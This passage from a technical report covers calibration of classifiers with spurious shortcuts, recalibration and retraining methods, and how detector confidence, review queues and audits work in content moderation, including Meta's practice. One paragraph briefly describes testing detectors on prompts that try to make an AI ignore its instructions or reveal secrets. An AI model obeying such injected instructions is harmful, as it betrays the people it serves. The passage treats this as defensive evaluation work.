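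The results on e-SNLI, a more ordinary collection of sentence pairs, support this reading. Tev1-0.8B was slightly underconfident there, with a mean confidence of 0.848 and an accuracy of 86.3%. A temperature fitted on e-SNLI would be close to 1 or a little below it, and would leave the overconfidence on HANS unchanged or make it worse. The correction reduced ECE on both datasets, so it almost certainly used a different temperature for each.

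The developer of a deployed detector has ordinary validation data but no labelled examples of the shift that will occur later. The figure of 0.042 therefore shows how well temperature scaling works for a developer who already has a few hundred labelled examples of the problem. That developer could also start to repair the labels.

The corrected model was also not much more useful than before. Its accuracy was still 66.3%. Its Brier score fell from 0.511 to 0.418, but Delaunay sums the squared errors for both labels, so a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.5 on this balanced set, slightly better than Tev1-0.8B did before the correction. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct one has the higher confidence only 68% of the time, and temperature scaling can't change that.

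Recalibration has to start from the probability each model gives its chosen answer, which is not the same as the "confidence" field it returns. Delaunay found that in four of the five models this field is 1 minus the normalised entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how concentrated they are. With two labels, a probability of 0.9 gives a "confidence" of 0.53. Clef-27B uses another formula, which would give 0.80 for the same probability.

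Recalibration can correct labels when the detector ranks texts well and only its threshold is wrong. Delaunay gave the models 250 prompts, half of which tried to make another AI system ignore its instructions or reveal secrets. Tev1-0.8B flagged only 9.6% of these attacks at the usual threshold of 0.5, but its AUROC was 0.933, meaning it scored a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless prompt about 93% of the time. Adding an offset in favour of "attack", or lowering the threshold, would catch many more attacks.

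A reversed shortcut damages the ranking itself. In the worked example, the AUROC after the attack is 0.10, and no offset changes that. A fitted correction with a negative factor would reverse the ranking, but the detector would then fail on ordinary posts. A correction can undo the effect of tone only if it treats angry posts differently from calm ones.

### A separate correction for each group

Kina and Petersen propose a correction of this kind. Since ordinary training calibrates each shortcut group to its own share of positive cases (99% and 1% for the two-cue detector), they recalibrate both groups as if the shares were equal. If $\pi_g$ is the share in group $g$ and $\pi^*$ is the common reference share, their formula amounts to a shift in log-odds:

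$$\text{new log-odds} = \text{old log-odds} - \log\frac{\pi_g}{1-\pi_g} + \log\frac{\pi^*}{1-\pi^*}$$

With a reference share of 50%, the last term is 0, so the correction subtracts log(0.99/0.01) = 4.595 from the log-odds of "fake" for every angry post and adds 4.595 for every calm one. This removes exactly what tone contributed and leaves only the encyclopedia check. Without retraining, the detector is then right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.80.

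Real scores don't split so neatly, so Kina and Petersen fit a separate recalibration curve for each group on validation data, with weights that make positive and negative cases count equally within the group. At test time, they apply the curve for each case's group.

They tested this on chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the shortcut was a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat one. In the training and validation data, 75% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, and the pattern was reversed for the others. The table gives the AUROC on one of their two datasets for a fully trained image classifier, DenseNet, and for two classifiers built on frozen medical image encoders.

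| Classifier | Aligned, before | Aligned, after | Misaligned, before | Misaligned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.995 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP encoder | 0.893 | 0.757 | 0.568 | 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight encoder | 0.898 | 0.730 | 0.642 | 0.893 |

For DenseNet, recalibration raised the AUROC on misaligned images from 0.23, a mostly backwards ranking, to 0.73. The aligned AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.73, although Kina and Petersen write in their discussion that both rose. This fall comes from giving up the shortcut, like the 19 points that the two-cue detector loses. With the two frozen encoders, the misaligned AUROC ended up well above the aligned one, which suggests that the correction went too far and penalised the drain.

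The improvement for DenseNet supports the paper's main conclusion. This kind of recalibration mostly keeps the order of the scores within each group, so it can produce a good ranking across groups only if the network already distinguished sick from healthy patients within each group. DenseNet's scores therefore still reflected the genuine cue, but the shortcut obscured it when patients were ranked across groups.

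This evidence applies only partly to text detectors. Kina and Petersen present a calibration method but report AUROC and not ECE, so the experiment doesn't establish that the corrected probabilities are accurate. The test set for this dataset had only 100 images. The method also needs to know the group of every case at test time. A misinformation detector would need a second classifier to measure tone, and posts which that classifier got wrong would be corrected with the wrong curve.

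The method also needs validation examples in which the spurious feature doesn't match the label. About a quarter of the medical validation images were exceptions of this kind. If tone matches the label in 99% of posts, 1,000 validation posts include only about five angry true ones and five calm false ones, which is very few for fitting two curves. The extreme set-up of Wan and colleagues has no exceptions because the match is perfect.

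### Retraining with counterfactual examples

Retraining can add exceptions to the shortcut that were missing from the original training data. In a second paper on spurious words, *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, Wang and Culotta (2020) generated training texts that keep the shortcut word but have the opposite label. One of their examples is a negative book review, "This was a free book that sounded boring to me". The word "free" is common in negative reviews, so a classifier learns to associate it with the negative label. Replacing "boring" with "interesting" gives a positive review that still contains "free". If every review with "free" had such a counterpart, the word would be equally common under both labels and would no longer predict the label.

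The difficulty is choosing which words to replace. Wang and Culotta first trained an ordinary classifier and took the words with the largest weights. They paired texts containing each word with texts that had the opposite label and contained a different high-weight word. They then removed those words and used BERT to measure how similar the remaining texts were in meaning. One close match was "It was a boring read" and "The book was great and long". A very close match suggests that the word decides the label. They then replaced all such words with antonyms and reversed the label.

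A classifier trained only on the original reviews lost between 10 and 37 percentage points of accuracy on reviews that people had minimally edited to reverse the sentiment. Adding generated reviews to the training data raised accuracy by 12 to 25 points. Using about 50 decisive words chosen by people, this method did about as well as training on 1,700 handwritten counterfactual reviews. The headline results measure only accuracy, not calibration error.

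Suppose a developer retrains the two-cue detector after giving every training post a counterpart with the same tone, the opposite label and the opposite result on the encyclopedia check. Tone now matches the label in exactly half of the training data, so its log-odds are 0, while the check is still right 80% of the time. In this ideal case, counterfactual training repairs both labels and confidence, because the retrained detector has a confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 80% on any mix of tones.

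The ideal case is hard to reach for misinformation. Reversing the sentiment of a review takes only a dictionary of antonyms, but turning a false claim into a true one takes knowledge of the facts. For example, correcting the claim that Thessaloniki is the capital of Greece requires knowing that the capital is Athens. A language model could write the counterparts, but each factual error would add a mislabeled text to the training data.

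### Retraining with weights and calibrated losses

A developer can also balance the data without writing new texts, by giving the rare ones more weight. If 10 of 1,000 training posts are misaligned, weighting each of them 99 times as heavily as an aligned post makes tone useless as a predictor. This produces the same detector as the ideal counterfactual data, except that ten posts now carry half the training weight. A wrong label on one of them does as much damage as wrong labels on 99 aligned posts.

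*Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (Zhou and Zhu, 2025) presents the Causally Calibrated Robust Classifier (CCR). CCR uses counterfactual reasoning to select features that plausibly determine the label, then trains with inverse propensity weighting, a general technique that gives more weight to cases that were less likely to appear in the data. According to the abstract, CCR achieves the best results among methods that don't need group labels, and sometimes matches methods that do. Although the method's name includes "calibrated", the abstract's claims are about robustness, and it doesn't mention ECE.

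*MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses cases where the shortcuts are unknown. It trains two networks in turn. The first network's cross-entropy loss includes a squared-error penalty meant to discourage overconfidence. The second network is trained to match the first's outputs with a random part of its own attention masked, so that it can't depend on a few fixed positions in the text. *MiMu* then applies Platt scaling to the second network's scores.

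The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of MiMu, ordinary training and sample reweighting, an older method that works only if the shortcut is known in advance. All three use BERT. The first two columns of figures are for models trained on MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs in which "never" is associated with contradiction, and the last two are for models trained on pairs of questions from Quora. PAWS contains pairs of sentences that use nearly the same words but don't always mean the same thing.

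| Training | MNLI, mismatched test set | HANS | PAWS, same meaning | PAWS, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.4 | 61.5 | 85.2 | 23.2 |
| Sample reweighting | 81.2 | 69.2 | 89.2 | 50.6 |
| MiMu | 83.8 | 70.7 | 69.8 | 54.6 |

MiMu gained 9.2 points on HANS. Its accuracy didn't fall on this MNLI test set, but it fell one point on the other. On PAWS, MiMu corrected many pairs with different meanings but got more pairs with the same meaning wrong. Part of that change is probably just a general shift toward answering "different". If the two kinds of pair count equally, MiMu averages 62% and sample reweighting 70%, so knowing the shortcut still helped.

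Zhao and colleagues plot ECE over the course of training. They report that the finished network is better calibrated than the ordinary one on data similar to the training data. On HANS, ECE fluctuates for every network but is lower overall for the finished one. They give no numbers, so readers can't tell how much of the error remained.

The squared-error penalty can't remove a shortcut in a case like the two-cue detector. On the training data, cross-entropy and squared error are both lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies, so a detector trained on their sum would still learn log-odds of 4.595 for tone. Zhao and colleagues tested the method with one part removed at a time, and their results partly support this. With the penalty but without the second network, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 65.5% on HANS but fell from 23.2% to 21.0% on the PAWS pairs with different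 meanings.

### Removing the shortcut at test time

Retraining requires labelled data and access to the model's weights, and a moderation team that rents a detector from another company may have neither. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, change the classifier's input and leave the classifier itself unchanged. A second language model rewrites each incoming text once for every value of the shortcut, for example once with a calm tone and once with an angry one. The classifier scores all the versions, and the method takes a weighted average of the probabilities. The original tone then has no influence, because the classifier scores every post in both tones.

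Wan and colleagues also rewrote texts before classification, but they retrained their detectors on the rewritten texts and tried to erase the shortcut. Matton and colleagues instead kept the shortcut visible and showed the classifier every value of it.

Their analysis assumes, as the two-cue detector does, that the genuine content and the shortcut are independent given the label. The log-odds for a version with shortcut value $s$ then split into two parts:

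$$\text{log-odds}(x, s) = \text{log-odds}^*(x) + \lambda(s), \qquad \lambda(s) = \log\frac{P(s \mid \text{fake})}{P(s \mid \text{real})}$$

The first part is the output of the best classifier that ignores the shortcut, and the second depends only on the shortcut. When the shortcut is tone, $\lambda$ is +4.595 for the angry version and −4.595 for the calm one.

The simplest average gives both versions equal weight. Suppose the encyclopedia check points to "fake". The detector gives the angry version a 0.997 probability of being fake and the calm version 0.039, so the average is 0.518. The label is "fake", as the genuine cue suggests, and such labels are right 80% of the time, regardless of how tone correlates with truth. But the confidence is only 0.518, so the detector is now badly underconfident, with an ECE of 0.28. Matton and colleagues prove that averaging with any fixed weights gives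 the same AUROC as the best classifier that ignores the shortcut, but that the probabilities are generally miscalibrated.

Weighting each tone by its probability in the training data, given the post's genuine content, also repairs the confidence. Among training posts that contradict the encyclopedia, 79.4% are angry, so the weights are 0.794 and 0.206, which give an average of exactly 0.80.

Someone who rents a detector doesn't know these weights. Matton and colleagues estimate them from the probability the language model assigns to each rewritten version. This works only if the model's probabilities match its training data, and if the versions differ in probability only because of the shortcut. An editor that writes clumsy angry posts would break the second condition. Their final method, Select-CTTA, therefore runs checks on unlabelled test data and uses equal weights if any check fails.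 One check is whether nearly all the weight goes to the same shortcut value on most texts.

The paper tests the methods on two text classification tasks with six language models. The abstract claims that Select-CTTA beats other test-time corrections and often approaches the performance of a model fine-tuned on balanced data, but it gives no figures for accuracy or ECE. Someone must first name the shortcut, and the method needs an editor that can change a post's tone without changing its facts. It requires at least one rewrite and one extra classification per post.

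If equal weights are the only option, ordinary recalibration becomes useful again. The averaged probability always rises with the probability that the best shortcut-free classifier would give, so a single recalibration curve can convert the first into the second. For the two-cue detector, a temperature of 0.052 raises the confidence from 0.518 to 0.80. A developer can fit this temperature on ordinary validation data, even though those data share the shortcut, because the averaged predictions are right 80% of the time there too. The same temperature stays correct when tone reverses. The developer has to fit it after averaging, since a temperature fitted before would be 1 and change nothing.

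## Using detector confidence in content moderation

A platform can use a detector's score to remove posts automatically above a threshold, send uncertain posts to human reviewers, or order the review queue so that people see the most suspicious posts first. Ordering the queue is the safest use because a person still reads each post before the platform removes it. The other two uses depend on calibration, so a confidently wrong detector does more harm there.

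### The cost of each mistake

The right threshold for removal depends on what mistakes cost. Write $C_{FP}$ for the cost of removing a post that breaks no rule, $C_{FN}$ for the cost of leaving up a post that does, and $p$ for the probability that a post is a violation. Removing the post has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, and leaving it up has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Removal is cheaper when

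$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If a wrongful removal is 19 times as bad as a missed violation, the threshold for removal is 19/20, or 0.95. If both mistakes are equally bad, it is 0.5. For threats of violence, a platform might consider a miss four times as bad as a wrongful removal, which gives a threshold of 0.2.

In this rule, $p$ is the probability of a violation, not the detector's confidence in its label. A program that used that confidence instead would remove posts that the detector labels harmless with high confidence.

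A platform can also send posts to human reviewers. Suppose a missed violation has a loss of 1, a wrongful removal has a loss of 19, and review by someone who is always right has a loss of 0.2 per post. If $p$ is the probability that a post is a violation, review has a lower expected loss than leaving the post up when $p$ is above 0.2, and a lower expected loss than removing it when $19(1-p)$ is above 0.2, which means $p$ is below 0.989. The platform should therefore leave up posts below 0.2, review those between 0.2 and 0.989, and remove the rest automatically. Without reviewers, the threshold for automatic removal would be 0.95.

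### Whether a threshold fixes the error rate

The argument for automatic removal is that a threshold of 0.95 keeps wrongful removals to at most 5% of all removals. This is true if the score is a probability and developers validated it on posts like those now being moderated. The two-cue detector stays well within this limit on posts like those in its training data. Removing every post with a score above 0.95 would remove 500 of 1,000 such posts, and 495 of those would be fake.

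There is often reason to doubt that a detector's score is a probability. Liu and colleagues excluded online moderation services, including Perspective and OpenAI's moderation tool, from their tests because these services return scores that "cannot be simply interpreted as probability".

A calibrated score can also give the probability of something other than a rule violation. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* that a comment's label can depend on how a rater understands the comment or the guidelines. A detector trained on such labels estimates the probability that a rater will call a comment toxic, which can differ from the probability that the comment breaks a particular platform's rules.

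In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) tested a RoBERTa detector of machine-written text and found no threshold that worked well. At the default of 0.5, it caught 98.5% of machine-written texts but also flagged 76.3% of abstracts written by people. At 0.9999, the false alarms disappeared, but the detector caught only 1.2% of machine-written texts. If 100 of 1,000 abstracts submitted to a conference were machine-written, the detector at a threshold of 0.5 would flag about 98 of them along with 687 of the 900 written by people, so only one flag in eight would be correct.

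Creanga and Dinu think the detector mistakes formal writing for machine writing. But they also report an AUROC of 1.000 for the same kind of abstracts, which would mean practically every machine-written text scores above every human one. Some threshold would then separate the two groups almost perfectly, and recalibration would solve the problem. This AUROC is inconsistent with their other results, because if 1.5% of machine-written texts score below 0.5 and 76.3% of human texts score above it, the AUROC can't exceed 0.989. The study covers only one detector and only English, so 76.3% is not a general estimate of how often such detectors classify human writing as machine-written.

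The premise that today's posts resemble the validation data is harder to check, because the usual measures can improve while a detector gets worse. Kivlichan and colleagues trained BERT on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and then applied it to about a million news-site comments. Its AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.78, but its accuracy rose from 92.3% to 96.3% and its Brier score improved from 0.055 to 0.025.

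Accuracy and Brier score both improved on the news sites because a smaller share of comments there were toxic, about 2.5% compared with 9.6% on Wikipedia. Labeling every news comment harmless would be 97.5% accurate, and predicting a 2.5% chance of toxicity for every comment would give a Brier score of 0.0245, compared with the detector's 0.0246. Anyone who monitored only these two measures would have concluded that the detector worked better on the news sites.

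This premise also fails when a shortcut reverses. The two-cue detector gives each post a 0.997, 0.961, 0.039 or 0.003 probability of being fake, so its confidence is always above 0.95. If a platform sends posts to reviewers only when confidence is below 0.95, reviewers see no posts. On ordinary data, ten of every 1,000 posts are misaligned, and the platform handles all ten wrongly without review. If tone reverses completely, the platform removes all 500 true posts and leaves up all 500 false ones.

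If removing a true post counts as a loss of 19 and leaving up a false one counts as a loss of 1, the average loss on a misaligned post is 10, because half of these posts are true and get removed and half are false and stay up. Removing nothing would give an average loss of 0.5 per post, since half of all posts are false. The platform would therefore do better to switch the detector off once more than 5% of posts are misaligned.

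The review range of 0.2 to 0.989 limits the damage. After a complete reversal, reviewers would see 400 of the 500 true posts, and the platform would wrongly remove the other 100. But all 500 false posts would stay up, because none scores above 0.039.

### Sending uncertain posts to reviewers

A platform with few reviewers has to choose which posts they see. Kivlichan and colleagues compared two ways of choosing. One sends the comments with the highest toxicity scores, as platforms commonly do. The other sends the most uncertain ones, measured by $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$. They assumed that reviewers are always right, so the accuracy of the combined system is

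$$\text{combined accuracy} = \text{detector accuracy} + \alpha \times \text{RE}(\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of comments that reviewers see and RE, the review efficiency, is the share of those comments that the detector had labelled wrongly.

The study tested five ways of estimating uncertainty, with reviewers seeing between 0.1% and 20% of comments. Choosing comments for review by uncertainty rather than by toxicity score always gave a higher AUROC for the model and reviewers combined. On the Wikipedia comments, this switch helped more than any change to the model. It raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points, though the combined AUROC rose by only about 0.01. When reviewers saw a large share of comments, ranking by toxicity found errors more efficiently, but ranking by uncertainty still gave a higher combined AUROC.

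The two-cue detector shows why uncertainty is a better guide and what happens to it when a shortcut weakens. Reviewers see 100 of 1,000 posts, and the table gives the expected number of detector errors among those 100.

| Posts that reviewers see | 1% of posts misaligned | 20% of posts misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Least confident | 4 | 50 |
| Chosen at random | 1 | 20 |
| Highest probability of "fake" | Fewer than 1 | 6 |

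With 20% misaligned posts, reviewing the hundred posts the detector is least confident about raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, while reviewing the hundred highest-scoring posts raises it to only 80.6%. The rise from 4 errors to 50 among the least confident hundred is also a useful warning sign. A platform can detect it without extra work if it records how often reviewers overturn the detector and sends them a fixed number of posts. If it sends only posts below a fixed confidence of 0.95, the queue is empty and the platform misses the warning. A detector that used tone alone would give every post the same confidence, so ranking by uncertainty would be no better than choosing at random.

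Real reviewers make mistakes. If they are right with probability $r$ regardless of what the detector predicted, the gain from review becomes $\alpha\,(r + \text{RE} - 1)$, which is negative when reviewers are less accurate than the detector on the posts they see. In ordinary data, reviewers who are right 90% of the time would lower accuracy on the hundred least certain posts from 96% to 90%. When 20% of posts are misaligned, the same reviewers would raise it from 50% to 90%. Human review can therefore look like a waste of money when tested on ordinary data, even though it is valuable after a shift.

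Kivlichan and colleagues warn that a classifier that relies on surface cues may make high-confidence mistakes on comments such as counter-speech, which repeats hateful words to oppose them. Their method ranks comments by uncertainty, so it puts these comments at the back of the queue. They also tried focal loss, a training loss that gives less weight to easy examples and that other researchers have used against dataset bias. On the news comments, it raised the basic model's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.80 but made the model's uncertainty less useful for finding its mistakes.

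### Abstention and gaps between groups

When a classifier abstains on uncertain cases, its remaining decisions are normally more accurate. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that accuracy can improve little in the groups where a shortcut fails. They used five datasets of photographs, X-rays and texts, and formed a group for each combination of label and spurious attribute. Average accuracy rose in all five datasets as the classifier abstained more often.

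In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the spurious attribute was the presence of negation words. When the classifier abstained on half of all pairs, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group, but from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group. For comments in CivilComments that mention Christianity, worst-group accuracy sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender, worst-group accuracy fell steadily as the classifier abstained more.

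Jones and colleagues explain these results using the margin, which is the classifier's confidence (here half the log-odds of its predicted label) with a positive sign if the prediction is right and a negative sign if it is wrong. Abstaining removes the predictions with margins closest to zero. In most groups, this removes a larger share of the wrong predictions than of the right ones. But in a group with many confident mistakes, it can leave those mistakes in place and remove correct predictions made with low confidence.

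In the extreme case of the two-cue detector, raising the confidence threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the accuracy of automatic decisions from 99.0% to 99.7% on ordinary data but leaves it at 0% on misaligned posts.

This result is less bad for misaligned posts than it looks, because the higher threshold sends eight of the ten to reviewers, who may well get them right. Raising a threshold only withdraws automatic decisions and can't add wrong ones, so when a group's accuracy falls, the group has lost a larger share of its correct decisions than of its wrong ones. The gap matters most when no one reviews the undecided posts or when review comes too late to help.

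Jones and colleagues got better results from abstention by first training the classifier to be similarly accurate in every group. Abstention then improved accuracy in all groups, but this training requires group labels.

### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction sets a threshold that works even if the scores are not probabilities. In *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025) apply it to detectors of machine-written text. They score $n$ human-written texts, with higher scores for texts that appear less human. To flag at most a share $\alpha$ of future human texts, they sort the scores from lowest to highest, use the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold, and flag only texts that score higher. They used 5,000 texts, so for $\alpha = 0.01$ the threshold is the 4,951st score.

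This lowers the detection rate somewhat, and Zhu and colleagues reduce the loss by setting separate thresholds for texts of different lengths. On M4, a public collection of human and machine-written texts, the detector Fast-DetectGPT caught 75% of machine-written texts with $\alpha = 0.10$ and 62% with $\alpha = 0.01$. Creanga and Dinu's detector caught only 1.2% at 0.9999, but it was a different detector tested on a different selection of M4 texts.

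A limit of 1% false positives means that the detector flags at most 1% of human texts. It does not mean that 99% of flags are correct, as a moderator might assume. If 100 of 10,000 texts are machine-written, a detector that catches 62% of them and flags 1% of the human texts produces 62 correct flags and 99 false ones.

The guarantee also assumes that new human texts come from the same distribution as the calibration texts. Zhu and colleagues drew both from the same dataset, but a platform can't ensure that next month's posts will match its calibration texts. Suppose a platform calibrates the two-cue detector on true posts with $\alpha = 0.02$. The threshold is then 0.039, and the detector flags only angry true posts, which are 1% of all true posts. If that share rises to 20%, the detector flags 20% of true posts, ten times the 2% limit.

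Recalibrating the conformal method on recent true posts would restore its guarantee about true posts. But with 20% of true posts angry, the new threshold would be 0.997. No post scores above that, so the detector would flag nothing.

### How Meta uses confidence

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding actions against large spam attacks. Meta says that, after promising in January 2025 to make fewer mistakes, it switched off automated systems that made too many, raised the confidence thresholds for others, and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. It reports that mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025.

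A moderation system can make fewer mistakes without its removals becoming more reliable. When tone is fully reversed, raising the two-cue detector's threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 would cut wrongful removals from 500 to 100 per 1,000 posts, but every removal would still be wrong. Meta also removed less content in a range of policy areas over the same period, which by itself would reduce the number of mistakes.

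Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is a better measure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts it above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, and the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% and 92%, respectively, at the end of the first half of 2026. If calibrated scores above 0.95 had triggered every removal, precision would be at least 95%. Lower thresholds, reviewers' mistakes and overconfident scores could each explain why the reported figures are lower, but a single average isn't enough to determine which did.

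In early 2025, Meta was also using large language models to remove some posts from the review queue when the models were "highly confident" that the posts broke no rules. This saves reviewers' time, but a false post written in a calm tone that fooled the model would never reach a reviewer. Precision would not reveal the mistake, because it covers only content that the platform acted on.

In March 2026, Meta announced that more advanced AI systems would take over more enforcement over the next few years (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company would use fewer outside moderators. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that language models replaced about half of human moderation requests in 2025. Meta planned to raise this share above 90%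 for some types of content.

According to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026), Meta has said it will put AI first only where it consistently beats existing methods in all tests, and that people will still make the most complex decisions, such as final appeals over disabled accounts. Meta claims that its newest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. These figures come from internal tests. Infobae notes that they have not been independently verified, and that there is no published account of which languages the tests covered or what counted as a mistake. Even if correct, such averages can hide failures on misaligned posts.

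Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the company's moderation systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, reports that Meta that autumn blamed errors in its systems for restrictions on Lula's election campaign in Brazil, the No Kings coalition and a Florida Senate candidate. These reports don't establish that shortcuts or overconfident scores caused the problems, since ordinary software faults can have similar effects. Wrongful removals more than doubled for a brief period in late 2025, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes to a bug.

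In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Outsiders can use these reports to track a platform over time, but a single error rate for a whole system is also an average, so it can hide the same failures.

### Audits of live decisions

A platform can audit its detector's decisions on real posts instead of relying on validation data. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes such an audit, in which reviewers label a sample of the content Meta has acted on, and the company estimates precision from their labels, with a 95% range. Two people may label the same item, and a third decides if they disagree.

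An audit is a good way to deal with shift because it doesn't require calibrated scores or stable data. It would expose a reversed shortcut even if no one had thought of tone. But the sample must include confident decisions, chosen at random. An audit of uncertain posts alone would find nothing wrong with the two-cue detector, because its confidence never falls below 0.95. Appeals are not a random sample either, since many people never appeal and authors have no reason to report that their own false posts stayed up.

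A small audit can be useful. If a share $q$ of all decisions is correct, an estimate of $q$ from $n$ randomly sampled decisions has a standard error of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$. The table shows what to expect from a sample of 300 decisions.

| Decisions that are correct | Expected errors in 300 | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | 1.3 points | 92.5–97.5% |
| 91% | 27 | 1.7 points | 88–94% |
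| 80% | 60 | 2.3 points | 75–85% |

If the two-cue detector's accuracy drops from 99% to 80%, an audit of 300 decisions will find about 60 errors instead of three. If reviewers find no errors in 300 decisions, the true error rate is probably below 1%. Detecting smaller changes requires more labels. Meta illustrates its method with a range of 98% to 99%, which would require a simple random sample of about 2,300 decisions.

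A sample of all removals contains few cases from less common languages and topics. If a language accounts for 2% of removals, only about six of 300 audited cases will be in that language, so the platform needs a separate sample of about 300 cases for each language or topic it wants to assess. Meta labels content in several languages, but its headline figures combine them into one global average per platform.

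Missed violations are much harder to audit. Meta put the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook at 0.07–0.08% in early 2025. At that rate, 300 random posts would usually contain no violations, and finding 30 would take about 40,000 posts. Checking only posts with fairly high violation scores saves labels but misses the violations that the detector confidently classifies as harmless. Another option that needs fewer labels is to choose posts using signals that don't depend on the detector, such as user reports or view counts, and add a smaller random sample.

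Audit labels also have to be independent of the detector. Meta says it has begun using AI to help measure the prevalence of violating content. If a model that labels an audit sample relies on the same shortcut as the detector, it will make the same mistakes, and the audit will make the detector look more accurate than it is. Human reviewers can share the detector's bias too, particularly if they see its output before they decide.

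### Matching checks to failures

No single check finds every failure discussed here, and each failure calls for a different response.

| Failure | Check that can reveal it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Scores are too high or too low on ordinary posts | ECE on recent labelled posts | Recalibrate |
| A shortcut still matches the label | ECE by cue and label, or rewriting texts without the cue | Retrain before the cue reverses |
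| A shortcut has reversed | Random audit of confident decisions | Stop automatic removal, then retrain |
| Errors concentrate in one language or group | A separate audit sample for that group | Send more of its posts to reviewers |
| Violations stay up with a confident "harmless" label | Human labels on posts chosen without using the score | Retrain, and stop skipping review for such posts |
| Reviewers repeat the detector's mistakes | Second labels from people who can't see its verdict | Retrain reviewers and hide the verdict |

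The last column omits stricter thresholds because they do not reliably fix a shortcut. They reduce the number of automatic mistakes, but the most confident decisions can be the least accurate, as Li and colleagues found with deceptive comments.

Audits find a problem only after the platform has acted, so they have to be frequent. A platform that checks 300 random removals a week labels about 43 a day. If 20% of posts became misaligned overnight, the next day's sample for the two-cue detector would contain eight or nine wrongful removals, up from at most one on a normal day. The platform could stop automatic removal within a day or two, but it would still have to find and restore the posts it had already removed.
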